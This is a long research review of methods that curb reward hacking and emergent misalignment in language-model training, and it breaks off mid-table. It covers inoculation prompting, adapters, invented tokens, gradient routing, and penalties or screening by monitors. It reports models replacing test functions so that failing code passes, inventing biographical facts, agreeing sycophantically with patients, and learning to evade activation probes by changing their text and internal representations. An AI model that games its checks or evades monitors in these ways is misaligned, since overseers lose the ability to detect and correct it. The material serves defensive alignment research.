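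The researchers asked models to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, then fine-tuned each model on its own false answers or on another model's, with the request still in the prompt. They discarded answers containing certain words or letters, because a model trained on exactly what it would have written anyway would learn almost nothing. They later repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 on insecure code written for teaching. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the training cue was present.

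| Model and data | Trained on another model's responses | Trained on its own responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false answers, first filter | about 12% | about 12% |
| Qwen3-32B, false answers, stricter filter | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, false answers, longer request | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

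Training GPT-4.1 on its own responses also stopped it misbehaving under prompts that were similar or opposite to the request for false answers. The benefit was unreliable in Qwen, which may be partly due to the choice of filter. Only 22% of Qwen's own answers passed the first filter, compared with 45% for the stricter one, so the answers that passed the first filter were less typical of what Qwen would write.

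A finer comparison supports this explanation. The researchers collected false answers from five models and ranked them by their probability under the model being trained. After DeepSeek trained with inoculation on the most probable answers, 0.2% of its later answers were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was present. This rose to 8.7% for training answers at the fourth of five probability levels. Without inoculation, the rate under the same prompt was between 17.9% and 24.9%, so inoculation gave some protection even with the prompt present. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports partial protection in this situation, using models with 6.9 billion parameters.

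Reasoning seemed to help as well. When DeepSeek trained on Qwen's false answers together with Qwen's reasoning, 3.1% of its answers were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 18.4% in the earlier experiment. The proposed explanation is that the reasoning gives an innocent motive, such as a user's request for a wrong answer. However, the rate was only 6.3% when DeepSeek trained on the same answers without the reasoning, so most of the drop must have another cause. Answer length is one candidate, since the filter allowed at most 8 words in the earlier experiment and required at least 20 in this one.

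Reinforcement learning on real tasks most resembles the conditions that used the model's own responses and those that included reasoning, which generally left less conditional misalignment. The insecure code and persona experiments are closer to fine-tuning on collected data. None of the experiments combined the model's own responses with reasoning, and none used a reward. The model's own responses were sampled in a single round before training, whereas a model in reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses and may discover new hacks.

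*Conditional misalignment* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning environments. They tested without the inoculation prompt, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if something like that prompt returned. When they instead inserted permission to hack into finished episodes and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially on agent tasks.

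*Conditional misalignment* suggests that inoculation works less well when models already associate a behaviour strongly with malice, and that they associate reward hacking with malice less strongly than insecure code or a Nazi persona. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that Anthropic's general prompts worked well in on-policy reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific prompts for the best results in fine-tuning. The cues that fine-tuning leaves may therefore be a poor guide to those that reinforcement learning leaves.

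### Would any fixed prompt do?

A second objection is that part of the benefit may come from having any fixed sentence in the training prompts, whatever its content. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this effect conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*.

A later study examined seven set-ups from the two original papers, adding prompts unrelated to the unwanted trait, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In several set-ups these prompts also suppressed traits. On a dataset of reward hacks, unrelated prompts moderately reduced emergent misalignment. They had no such effect in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, and the attempt to repeat the programming experiment was inconclusive.

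Riché and Warncke also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, so that the model had no fixed wording to rely on. This often restored the desired trait but usually brought back some of the unwanted trait too. On the reward-hack data, it removed most of inoculation's effect on emergent misalignment. That result is hard to interpret because varying the wording may also have weakened the request.

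The controls with unrelated instructions count against the strongest version of this objection. Tan and colleagues' placebo prompt for insecure code was just as fixed as the real one but didn't work. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that requests for the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Strong requests cut the rate from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

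But a placebo that works less well than the request may still account for part of the benefit. A fair estimate would compare three training runs:

share due to the request's meaning = (rate after placebo − rate after request) ÷ (rate after no prompt − rate after request)

Suppose the model misbehaves 40% of the time after training without an added prompt, 25% after training with a placebo and 5% after training with the request. The request's meaning then accounts for 20 of the 35 points of reduction, or 57%, and any fixed sentence would have produced the rest. Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation works well, it works mainly through the request's meaning rather than through conditionalization, but that the split between the two varies too much between set-ups for a general estimate. Most of their comparisons use a single training run per condition.

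If the training prompt describes everything the data would teach, such as reward-hacking code that works only on the given test, the model may learn almost nothing. It would then behave well later only because it had learned so little. This can't fully explain the results of Wichers and colleagues' programming experiment, because some of the inoculated models became better at the task. It is still a good reason to check that an inoculated model has gained the intended skill.

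### Adding clean examples

One repair is stratified inoculation, which mixes in clean examples without the request. The procedure in *Don't Inoculate Everything* has four steps.

1. Select a small set of examples that show the desired skill and almost certainly lack the unwanted behaviour.
2. Give these clean examples varied prompts that don't request the behaviour. Some are neutral, some are unrelated statements, and others tell the model not to do what the inoculation prompt asks.
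3. Put the inoculation prompt above all the other examples.
4. Repeat the clean examples so that they take up more of the training, without increasing its total length.

In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and repetition raised their share of training to 25%. The researchers tested six pairs of traits on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The unwanted traits included sycophancy and dangerous advice, but not reward hacking. In every case, when prompts didn't request the unwanted trait, the models showed less of it than with ordinary inoculation. They also kept more of the desired trait on average. Emergent misalignment was lower in all three experiments with harmful advice.

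Repeating the clean examples helps on its own, because the model sees more examples without the bad behaviour. To separate this effect, the researchers also tested standard inoculation with the clean examples repeated as often as in stratified inoculation, but with the request still above them. This did better than standard inoculation without the repetition, but stratified inoculation did better still, so the prompts above the clean examples also matter.

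The method's main difficulty is finding clean examples. Replacing some of them with examples that contained the unwanted behaviour substantially increased leakage, while putting the inoculation prompt above clean examples did little harm. For reward hacking, a monitor that selects the clean set should therefore err towards flagging too many examples.

If 9,000 of 10,000 responses are hacks, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate leaves 900 hacks and 950 honest responses unflagged, so almost half of the unflagged set is hacks. If a lower threshold gives 99% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, 90 hacks and 700 honest responses remain, so hacks make up 11% of the set. That set still contains 7.9% of all responses, more than the 5% used in the experiments.

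Stratified inoculation doesn't prevent misbehaviour when someone explicitly asks for it. The researchers weakened this response by pairing some of the requests in training with clean answers. Misbehaviour on request fell roughly in proportion to the share of answers replaced, up to 50%, the highest share they tested, but didn't disappear. They also tied the behaviour to a password that a provider could strip from incoming messages. Africa and Holmes later found that variants of the password could still trigger the behaviour.

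### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

*Inoculation Adapters* describes another fix, which replaces the written request with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed.

1. Train one adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the data that mixes the wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, the second has less reason to learn it.
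3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

The first adapter can be trained on a different kind of data from the second. In one experiment, researchers trained the first on general conversations rewritten to be misaligned and the second on dangerous sports advice in French. First adapters trained on unrelated data suppressed the trait about as well as those trained on closely matched data, so a developer could perhaps reuse one for several tasks.

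An adapter can also supply a trait that no prompt will elicit. In one test, the training data was French written in a cipher that the model couldn't produce on instruction. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, but the adapter method let it learn French without reliably learning the cipher. The adapter method also suppressed hate speech in a model where prompting had been ineffective because the model refused to write hate speech when asked.

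In three experiments that looked for unexpected cues, inoculation prompting left several and the basic adapter method added none. An automated audit also found none, though the researchers call this weak evidence. They argue that nothing in ordinary use can act as the cue once the first adapter is gone.

Their controls partly support Riché and Warncke. An adapter with random weights had no effect, but one carrying an unrelated trait still somewhat suppressed both the wanted and unwanted traits. The model may have tied what it learned to that adapter's presence, so a low rate of misbehaviour after the adapter is removed doesn't prove that the model never learned the unwanted trait.

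On average across nine set-ups, the basic method also reduced the desired trait more than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that learn when to weaken the frozen adapter kept more of the desired trait, but suppressed the unwanted one less and left more unexpected cues. The averages have wide confidence intervals, so the size of any overall improvement is unclear. None of the nine set-ups tested reward hacking. When Africa and Holmes tried the basic method on sports advice, it reduced misbehaviour on request in two of three models but erased the desired trait.

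### A token that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes keep a cue in the prompt, but one that users can't enter. They call the method neologism inoculation because it adds an invented word to the model's vocabulary.

The method starts with about a thousand pairs of answers to the same requests. In each pair, one answer has the unwanted trait and the other doesn't. The pairs are turned into questions that use a new token as the name of the trait, such as which of two answers shows more of it. Training changes only the two lists of numbers that represent the token on input and output, which together take up about 20 kilobytes.

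The second stage is a form of stratified inoculation. Half of the training examples show the trait and have only the new token as their system prompt. The other half are clean examples under ordinary prompts. The developer deletes the token's embedding before releasing the model. Users then can't enter the token, because whatever they type is split into tokens from the original vocabulary.

The table compares this method with stratified inoculation, using results averaged over three training runs. For the reward-hack dataset, the default columns show a score out of 100 for gaming a stated metric, and the last two show the share of misaligned answers when a user asks for the behaviour in English. For MBPP, the set of simple programming exercises, all columns show the percentage of solutions that hard-code the visible test.

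| Data and model | Default, no inoculation | Default, stratified | Default, new token | On request, stratified | On request, new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacks, Qwen | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Reward hacks, Gemma | 80.7 | 17.7 | 15.3 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacks, OLMo | 44.2 | 31.3 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| MBPP, Qwen | 96.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| MBPP, Gemma | 98.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 80.1 | 73.7 |
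| MBPP, OLMo | 87.1 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 80.9 | 10.4 |

The new token's main advantage over stratified inoculation is that it makes the behaviour harder to request. The two methods differ little by default, except on reward hacks with OLMo, and the new token also had a larger pool of clean examples. When Africa and Holmes gave stratified inoculation the same pool, its default scores on reward hacks were 15.5 for Qwen, 15.4 for Gemma and 22.2 for OLMo.

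Gemma still hard-coded most solutions on request, but it had done so 96.9% of the time before any fine-tuning. A method that controls what a model learns in fine-tuning can't be expected to remove a behaviour the model already had. The inoculated models wrote correct code for 56–65% of problems, similar to or slightly below the share with stratified inoculation.

The token did worse on the other two tasks that Wichers and colleagues had used. In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time by default, only slightly less often than without inoculation. OLMo did so 18.1% of the time, more often than without inoculation. Typed text couldn't imitate the token here either, so users' prompts weren't triggering the behaviour by acting as the cue. The models had learned to agree more often in general.

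Sycophancy may be a hard case for any form of inoculation, because a good answer has to correct the user as well as avoid agreeing. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the arithmetic benchmark so that models couldn't use shortcuts, and found that inoculation prompting rarely produced real corrections.

On the Reddit replies, harassment scores when a user asked for hostility ranged from 40.6 to 54.2 with the token and from 24.8 to 26.4 after stratified inoculation. Qwen and OLMo had followed such requests before fine-tuning, which may explain part of their scores. Gemma had scored only 13 before fine-tuning, so its rise to 54.2 shows that training made it more likely to comply.

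The method also needs a separate token and matched pairs for each task, and the choice of token affects the result. Four tokens trained in the same way for Qwen's programming task led to hard-coding rates between 4% and 14%, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to pick a good one beforehand. OLMo lost part of the desired trait in the main experiments on harmful advice and unpopular tastes.

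### Hiding the trait or deleting it

When Africa and Holmes put the token back into a finished model, the unwanted trait returned, so their method hides the trait rather than deleting it. They suggest this could help developers reserve some knowledge, such as offensive cybersecurity skills, for trusted users. For reward hacking, it is mostly a remaining risk, because anyone who has the weights and the token's numbers can restore the behaviour. Stronger attacks without the token also recovered part of it from Gemma and OLMo on sports advice, though not from Qwen.

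Gradient routing aims to delete the trait. During fine-tuning it sends the updates from examples flagged as harmful into a separate set of parameters, and the developer removes those parameters before using the model. Africa and Holmes compared their token with GRAFT, a version of this method that Ward and colleagues developed in 2026.

In the main experiments, the trait leaked less with GRAFT than with the token in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model. On the reward-hack dataset, GRAFT's default scores were 11.4 for Qwen, 15.2 for Gemma and 13.7 for OLMo, and at most 0.2% of answers were misaligned when a user asked for the behaviour.

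But GRAFT often removed useful learning too. On sports advice, Gemma kept the desired trait in 13% of answers with GRAFT and 89% with the token, although OLMo kept it more often with GRAFT. On MBPP, Gemma wrote correct code for 32.3% of problems with GRAFT and 62.8% with the token. The GRAFT run with Qwen failed and produced almost no correct solutions.

Both methods had perfect labels in these experiments, which probably favours the token method. Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT to tolerate a monitor that misses some harmful examples, whereas the token method relies on clean examples. The results for stratified inoculation suggest that hacks mistaken for clean examples would make the token method leak more.

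## Using flags in training: penalties, screening and inoculation in one environment

Experiments on monitors and on inoculation prompting mostly use different models, tasks and hacks, which makes the defences hard to compare. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares them by training one model on one set of problems with penalties, with screening and with inoculation prompts. The researchers measured how often the model hacked and how well it could still program. They posted the results in December 2025, and Wong and colleagues published a larger study of the same environment in 2026.

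### An environment where hacking emerges from training

The model is Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched off. The tasks are medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, with 992 for training and 113 for testing. Before training, the model solves about 20% of the training problems and 12% of the test problems.

The loophole is the replaceable test function described earlier, which a developer could easily introduce by mistake. The environment defines run_tests() before it runs the model's code, so if the model defines a function with the same name, the model's version replaces the original. The prompt names the function but doesn't mention that the model can replace it.

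A response is a hack if it passes the model's own version of the test function and fails the real tests. Some of the replacement functions did nothing, some printed the results without checking them, and others compared the program's output with wrong answers that the model had chosen to match it.

Many earlier experiments had prompted or fine-tuned a model to hack, but the researchers wanted hacking to emerge from the reward alone. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. Without a defence, it discovered the loophole in every run, after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, at step 200, it hacked in 79% of its responses to the test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The test prompts used other names for the function, so the model had learned to do more than write the name "run_tests". A baseline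 model, trained on the same problems without the loophole, almost never hacked.

The model might have misunderstood what the function was for. To check this, the researchers explained in the prompt that the function raises an error if any test fails. The model still learned to hack, but its hack rate was about 21%, compared with 79% under the original prompt. Some of the original hacking may therefore have come from confusion, although the researchers trained only one model with the longer prompt.

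### What a penalty and screening do to the update

The penalty is 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests, so a hack that the monitor catches scores only the 0.5 points for format, as an honest failure does. Screening removes flagged rollouts before GRPO calculates the group's mean and standard deviation, so they don't affect which responses the update makes more likely.

Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains four correct solutions, eleven honest failures and one hack, which the monitor catches. With the penalty, the group mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.30, so the hack has an advantage of −0.58 and training makes it less likely. With screening, the hack has no advantage, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

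If no attempt in the group solves the problem, the two methods have the same effect, because the penalised hack gets the same reward as the fifteen failures and every advantage is zero.

### When a penalty makes hacking unprofitable

Real monitors miss some hacks and wrongly flag some honest responses. Whether hacking still pays depends on six quantities:

- f, the reward for the right format
- c, the reward for a correct solution
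- p, the penalty
- s, the solve rate, meaning the share of honest attempts that succeed
- r, the monitor's recall
- q, its false-positive rate

If every hack fools the tests, the average rewards are:

hack: f + c − rp

honest attempt: f + sc − qp

An honest attempt earns more on average when

p(r − q) > c(1 − s)

The left side is the extra penalty for a hack, and the right side is the extra reward. The format reward cancels because both kinds of response receive it.

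Wong and colleagues give an example with a monitor that is 90% accurate, meaning it has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. They put the solve rate at about 35% when hacking begins.

hack: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

(Their explanation mentions false alarms only on correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires the monitor to flag 10% of all honest attempts, including failures.)

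With a 70% accurate monitor, the result reverses, and a hack earns 1.4 on average while an honest attempt earns 0.65. For honest attempts to earn more, the monitor's accuracy has to exceed 1 − s/2 (82.5% here), assuming that the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution and that the monitor is equally accurate on hacks and honest responses. A developer with the 70% monitor could instead raise the penalty above 4.9, but false alarms would then reduce the average reward for an honest attempt to about 0.1.

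The condition is harder to meet on difficult problems. At a solve rate of 20%, the model's average on the training problems at the start, honest attempts and hacks both earn 0.8 with the 90% monitor. On a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 and a hack still earns 0.8. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same problem, so training can still encourage hacking on the hardest problems even if the penalty deters it on average. The penalty would have to exceed 3.75 to deter hacking on those problems too.

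### Penalties with five monitors

The researchers tested five monitors, using each for penalties and for screening, with three training runs per combination. One monitor used the true labels. Two used the same labels with some flipped at random, to simulate accuracies of 90% and 70%. The other two were an activation probe and a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered yes or no.

The probe and the judge both relied on information that a developer facing an unknown loophole would lack. The probe's training examples included hacks by models that had already learned to exploit this environment. The judge's instructions listed replacing the evaluation function as an example of reward hacking.

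The table compares the condition with the results when the researchers used four of these monitors for penalties. The rewards assume a solve rate of 35%. The judge was correct about 50% of the time during training and caught 85–95% of hacks, so it must have wrongly flagged about half or more of the honest responses.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt | Runs that ended above 20% hacking |
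|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0 of 3 |
| 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 of 3 |
| 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0 of 3 |
| Judge | about 90% | about 50% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 of 3 |

The condition predicts hacking with the last two monitors, but the only run with widespread hacking used the 90% monitor. That was one run out of three, which could be bad luck. The lack of widespread hacking in all six runs with the last two monitors is harder to attribute to chance. Even if each of those runs had only a 50% chance of widespread hacking, all six would avoid it less than 2% of the time.

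One possible reason is that the condition compares two established habits, but the model first has to discover the hack. At a rate of 0.09% and 256 rollouts per step, a hack or an attempted hack occurs only about once every four steps. Random penalties also weaken the effect of each discovery on training. A single hack that the monitor misses among fifteen honest failures has an advantage of 3.87, but if the monitor wrongly penalises five of those failures, the rewards vary more and the advantage falls to about 2.2. Hacking might then need more than the 200 training steps to emerge. Wong and colleagues later trained for 400 steps to put the monitors under more stress.

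The judge's mistakes were probably also less random than assumed in the condition. On a held-out set of responses, it was 67% accurate at identifying successful hacks, but 84% accurate when attempted hacks were counted too. Many of its apparent false alarms were therefore responses that replaced the test function without meeting the strict definition of a hack. Penalising them discourages the behaviour that leads to hacks.

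The same effect could explain why the probe did so well. With the probe as a penalty, no run learned to hack. Each run had at most 3 hacks and 10 attempted hacks, out of about 51,000 rollouts. The probe was 80% accurate during training but did better than the 90% monitor, whose three runs averaged 15% hacking. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking, but they did not establish this. The gap is also due to a single bad run. The later study used ten runs per monitor and a probe trained on other kinds of deception. In that study, randomly degraded labels did at least as well as the probe.

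A training run monitored with the probe also used more compute, taking about 3.5 hours on five GPUs, compared with 3 hours on four without a monitor. The researchers think a better implementation would reduce the difference.

### Why screening let more hacks through

Screening with the true labels removed every hack from the update, and the researchers expected this to prevent hacking completely. The trained models still hacked 0.9% of the time, compared with about 0% for models trained with the penalty, and the rate was slowly rising in some runs.

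The cause seems to be correct solutions that also replace the test function. They pass the real tests, so the true labels don't count them as hacks, and they earn the full reward. Training therefore encourages the model to replace the test function. When it does this on a problem it can't solve, the result is a hack. Screening removes that hack but doesn't teach the model to avoid it. The problem was much more visible in the later study, where hacking emerged in four of ten runs despite perfect labels.

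Broadening what the monitor flags might help. If it flagged every response that replaced the test function, even when the solution was correct, screening would also remove the examples that teach the model to replace the function. For this reason, Wong and colleagues later combined screening with a monitor that flags more responses, accepting more false alarms.

With less accurate monitors, screening failed more often. One of the three runs with the probe and two of the three with the judge learned to hack. Across all five monitors, 4 of the 15 screening runs ended above 20% hacking, compared with 1 of the 15 penalty runs. The difference is in the direction expected from the mechanism, but it is weak evidence by itself, because five such runs would be split at least this unevenly about a third of the time if the two methods were equally effective.

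Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or 40–60%, so an average over three runs is a poor guide to a typical run. For example, the 15% average for the 90% monitor probably combines two runs near zero with one near 45%. Monitor accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the amount of hacking, partly because even poor monitors prevented hacking in many runs.

### The cost to programming ability

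The monitor's accuracy mattered more for what the model learned about programming. Accuracy during training correlated with the model's later performance at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. The judge, the least accurate monitor, harmed learning significantly more than the probe or the true labels did.

False alarms do this damage differently under screening and penalties. Screening discards honest rollouts, which leaves the model with fewer examples. A penalty applies to a whole response, because GRPO doesn't identify which part deserved the reward, so the model may learn to avoid good code from a wrongly flagged solution. At the same accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). That is a meaningful difference for a model that solved only about 12% of the test problems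 before training.

A developer choosing between the two must therefore weigh a possible reduction in hacking against some loss of skill. The researchers suggest that penalising only the part of the response that contains the hack might avoid this loss, but this would require a monitor that can locate the hack in the code.

With the true labels, both methods produced models that programmed better than the baseline, which had trained without any loophole. The researchers did not expect this. They suggest the baseline model may have learned something similar to attempted hacking, such as writing its own test functions that served no purpose, but they haven't confirmed it.

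The improvement was statistically significant, but the test compared average scores problem by problem. It is therefore evidence that the result would hold for other problems, but much weaker evidence that it would hold for other training runs. Wong and colleagues were less optimistic after the larger study, and concluded that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

### A penalty that was too small

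The run in which hacking broke out despite the 90% monitor shows how hacking can grow even when the monitor catches most of it. Around step 50, the monitor missed a few hacks. Because there were so few hacks, the missed ones raised the average reward for hacks above the average for all responses. If a step contains three hacks and the monitor misses one, the hacks earn 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, an average of 1.5. A monitor with 90% recall would miss at least one of three hacks 27% of the time.

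By around step 100, about 50 of the 256 rollouts in each step were hacks, enough for their average reward to settle near the expected 0.8. This was still more than the 0.5 most honest failures earned, so training continued to favour hacking.

*Steering RL Training* and the 2026 paper draw opposite conclusions from the same figure of 0.8. The 2026 paper compares it with the average honest attempt, which earns 1.25, and concludes that hacking lowers the reward. *Steering RL Training* compares it with a failed attempt and concludes that hacking raises the reward. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the comparison with failures is the relevant one whenever the model can't solve the problem. The 35% solve rate is an average over problems, and probably includes many that the model almost never solves.

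The researchers propose raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points. The average reward for a hack would then be:

0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.10

With the larger penalty, an honest failure would earn 0.1 on average, even counting false alarms, so hacking would no longer be the better strategy on any problem. However, a correct solution that the monitor wrongly flagged would earn −0.5, less than an honest failure that it did not flag. The researchers did not test this penalty in these runs.

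### Screening that removed too much

Screening fails in a different way when the monitor flags too many responses. Each flag shrinks the remaining group, so a hack the monitor misses has more influence on the update. Correct solutions are rare in this environment, and if screening removes them too, the missed hack may be the only response left with a high reward.

An invented group of 16 rollouts contains three correct solutions, twelve failures and one hack that the monitor missed. If the monitor raises no false alarms, the hack and the correct solutions each have an advantage of 1.73, so training encourages both honest success and hacking. If the monitor wrongly removes the three correct solutions and five of the failures, only seven failures and the hack remain. The hack's advantage then rises to 2.65, and no other rollout has a positive advantage.

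This happened in one of the runs that used the probe for screening. The probe was accurate at first, but its accuracy fell sharply and it began to flag more than half of all rollouts. Hacks soon made up the vast majority of the unflagged rollouts. In a run with the judge, which eventually flagged nearly everything, hacks came to make up almost 100% of the unflagged responses.

A developer can watch for this failure without knowing which responses are hacks, by tracking the share of rollouts the monitor removes during training. A sudden rise means that either the model is hacking much more or the monitor has become less reliable, and both are good reasons to stop the run. The researchers saw each of the two failures in only one or two runs, so it is unclear how common they are.

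### Inoculation in the same environment

For inoculation, the researchers looked for system prompts that made the untrained model hack more often and presented hacking as acceptable. One prompt told the model that its only objective was to pass the evaluation tests. Another said the task was part of a search for weaknesses in a training environment and asked the model to exploit any it found. A third described the loophole, saying that a replacement test function that never raises an error would get full marks. The researchers used this description both alone and with other prompts.

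The model hacked during training, as inoculation intends, in every run except one with the prompt about passing the tests.

The protection was only partial once the researchers removed the request, and it varied greatly between runs. Some models rarely hacked in the test, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt combined the instruction to pass the tests with the description of the loophole, but it also reduced programming performance the most. A penalty based on the probe was clearly more reliable in this environment, although the probe had the advantage of being trained on known hacks.

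These results are weaker than those from supervised fine-tuning, where inoculation greatly reduced hard-coding and some models got better at programming. The researchers don't see a contradiction, since the supervised results also varied a lot between prompts. But the two settings differ in ways that could make inoculation less effective here.

In reinforcement learning the model keeps finding new hacks, so it is even more important that the inoculation prompt strongly elicits hacking from the start. The instruction to pass the tests doesn't do this, because an honest solution also follows it. Describing the loophole should elicit hacking more strongly, which is consistent with the better protection from the combined prompt.

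Inoculation did work in reinforcement learning in Khalifa and colleagues' number game, which supports this explanation. Fine-tuning had already primed those models to hack, whereas Qwen3-4B almost never replaced test functions at the start. Qwen3-4B had much more to learn during training, and some of what it learned remained when the request was removed.

The model probably lost programming ability for the same reason as in the number game, where a request led it to hack in nearly every rollout, leaving it few chances to learn the task.

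Another difference is that the sentence naming the test function appeared in every training prompt and, with a different function name, in the test prompts. The model may have learned to treat that sentence as a cue for hacking, in which case removing the inoculation prompt would remove only one of two cues. The researchers did not test this or try recontextualization, which should produce fewer hacks during training.

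The most protective prompt describes the loophole explicitly, and a developer who knows the loophole well enough to do that could usually fix it. The researchers add that such a description makes inoculation much less general. They did not measure whether any of the prompts kept hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour.

### Where a measure of effort would fit

The comparison did not include a measure of reasoning effort. TRACE could not have worked in these runs, because the model wrote no chain of thought to cut short. The researchers name reasoning models as a next step, and TRACE could be tested on those.

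TRACE's F1 score of around 0.6 in code could mean, as in the earlier example, that it catches 60% of hacks and 40% of its flags are wrong. If its flags were used to apply a penalty of 3 at a solve rate of 35%, that recall would be too low to meet the deterrence condition even without false alarms, because 3 × 0.6 is 1.8 and the condition requires more than 1.95. If half of all responses were hacks, TRACE would also wrongly flag 40% of the honest ones, and the penalty would have to exceed 9.75. The runs with the 70% monitor suggest that a weaker penalty might still delay hacking, but they lasted only 200 steps.

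## What happens when the model is trained against its monitor

When a monitor's flags lower the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by not hacking or by producing hacks that the monitor misses. Monitor evasion is a change learned in training that makes a monitor less accurate on the model's hacks. It can develop without intent to deceive, because hacks that happen to escape the monitor get more reward than those it catches, and training makes them more common.

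*Steering RL Training* contained hints of this. In runs where the model learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten steps and the last ten, while in the other runs it changed little. There were too few runs to tell whether evasion had caused the drop. Wong and colleagues followed up with a much larger study that used 670 training runs and two new environments.

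### Three environments

All the experiments again use Qwen3-4B without a chain of thought. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They count a run as hacking if hacks outnumber correct responses during training, or if correctness falls below half its starting level.

The coding environment is the one with the replaceable test function. In the medical environment, the model answers a patient's question from an online forum. The patient adds a leading question, and the answer it suggests is right half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. The hack is to agree with the patient when the suggestion is wrong. The partial credit imitates a grader that favours pleasing answers.

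A correct answer always earns more, but before training the model answered only about 25% of the standard training questions correctly. A model that always agreed with the patient would earn 1 point on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75.

In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. Language models extract the factual claims and check them against Wikipedia. The reward adds up scores for detail (the number of claims, up to 15), correctness (the share that Wikipedia supports) and quality, with a deduction for very simple prose. The loophole is that detail counts double. Without a monitor, the model learned to invent facts, and its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. When all three scores counted equally, the trained model scored 0.37 for detail and 0.49 for correctness.

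### Two ways to get past a probe

In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues first used monitors that a developer might have before knowing about the loophole. One was an activation probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated datasets, and the other was Qwen3 235B acting as a judge. The penalty for each flag was again 3 points. In most runs, the model still learned to hack. The models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

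A hack can escape a probe because of what the model writes or because of how the model represents it internally. In semantic evasion, the model shifts towards responses that the probe was already bad at recognizing. In representation evasion, the model's activations change, so that the same text gets a lower score than it would have before training. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues ran the trained model's responses through the original model as well:

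representation drift = probe score on the trained model's activations − probe score on the original model's activations

Suppose that hacks score 0.9 at the start of training. Later, the model's hacks score 0.6 on the original model's activations and 0.3 on its own. The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 comes from a change in the text, and the drift is −0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

In every run with the probe penalty, the model began to hack by exploiting the probe's existing errors (semantic evasion). Representation evasion appeared only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. Both happened within the first 200 steps. A researcher who examined only the finished model would find both and could wrongly conclude that representation evasion had made the hacking possible.

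Representation evasion is the more worrying of the two because it may disrupt other tools that read the model's activations, without visibly changing the responses. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which this evasion appeared when the probe supplied most of the reward, or when training adjusted the model directly to lower the probe's score. In their own runs, an ordinary penalty was enough to cause it, even though the model received only a reward and no information about how the probe worked.

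The drift was fairly local to the layer the probe read, layer 22 of 36. Probes trained on the same data at other layers showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and a slight shift in the opposite direction at layers 27 and 35. This suggests that a probe at a distant layer could still work after the monitored layer has drifted. It would not help against semantic evasion, which exploits errors that the probes may share.

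### Why accuracy before training predicts little

Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 hacks, and the ten it misses are all of one type. If every hack gets a reward of 3.5 and the penalty for being caught is 3, caught hacks end up with 0.5 and missed hacks keep the full 3.5. Training therefore favours the type the monitor misses, and as that type replaces the others, recall falls from 90% towards zero. If the monitor instead missed 10% of every type at random, each type would get an average reward of 0.8, so training would not favour any of them and recall would stay at 90%.

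Wong and colleagues tested this idea by comparing their real monitors with simulated ones that make random errors. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved programming ability as well as, or better than, real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

Accuracy combines two kinds of error, so monitors with similar accuracy can deter hacking to different degrees. The last column below shows how much larger the average penalty is for a hack than for an honest attempt. Under the deterrence condition from the previous section, this difference must exceed 1.95 at a solve rate of 35%.

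| Monitor | Accuracy before training | Recall | False-positive rate | Extra penalty for a hack |
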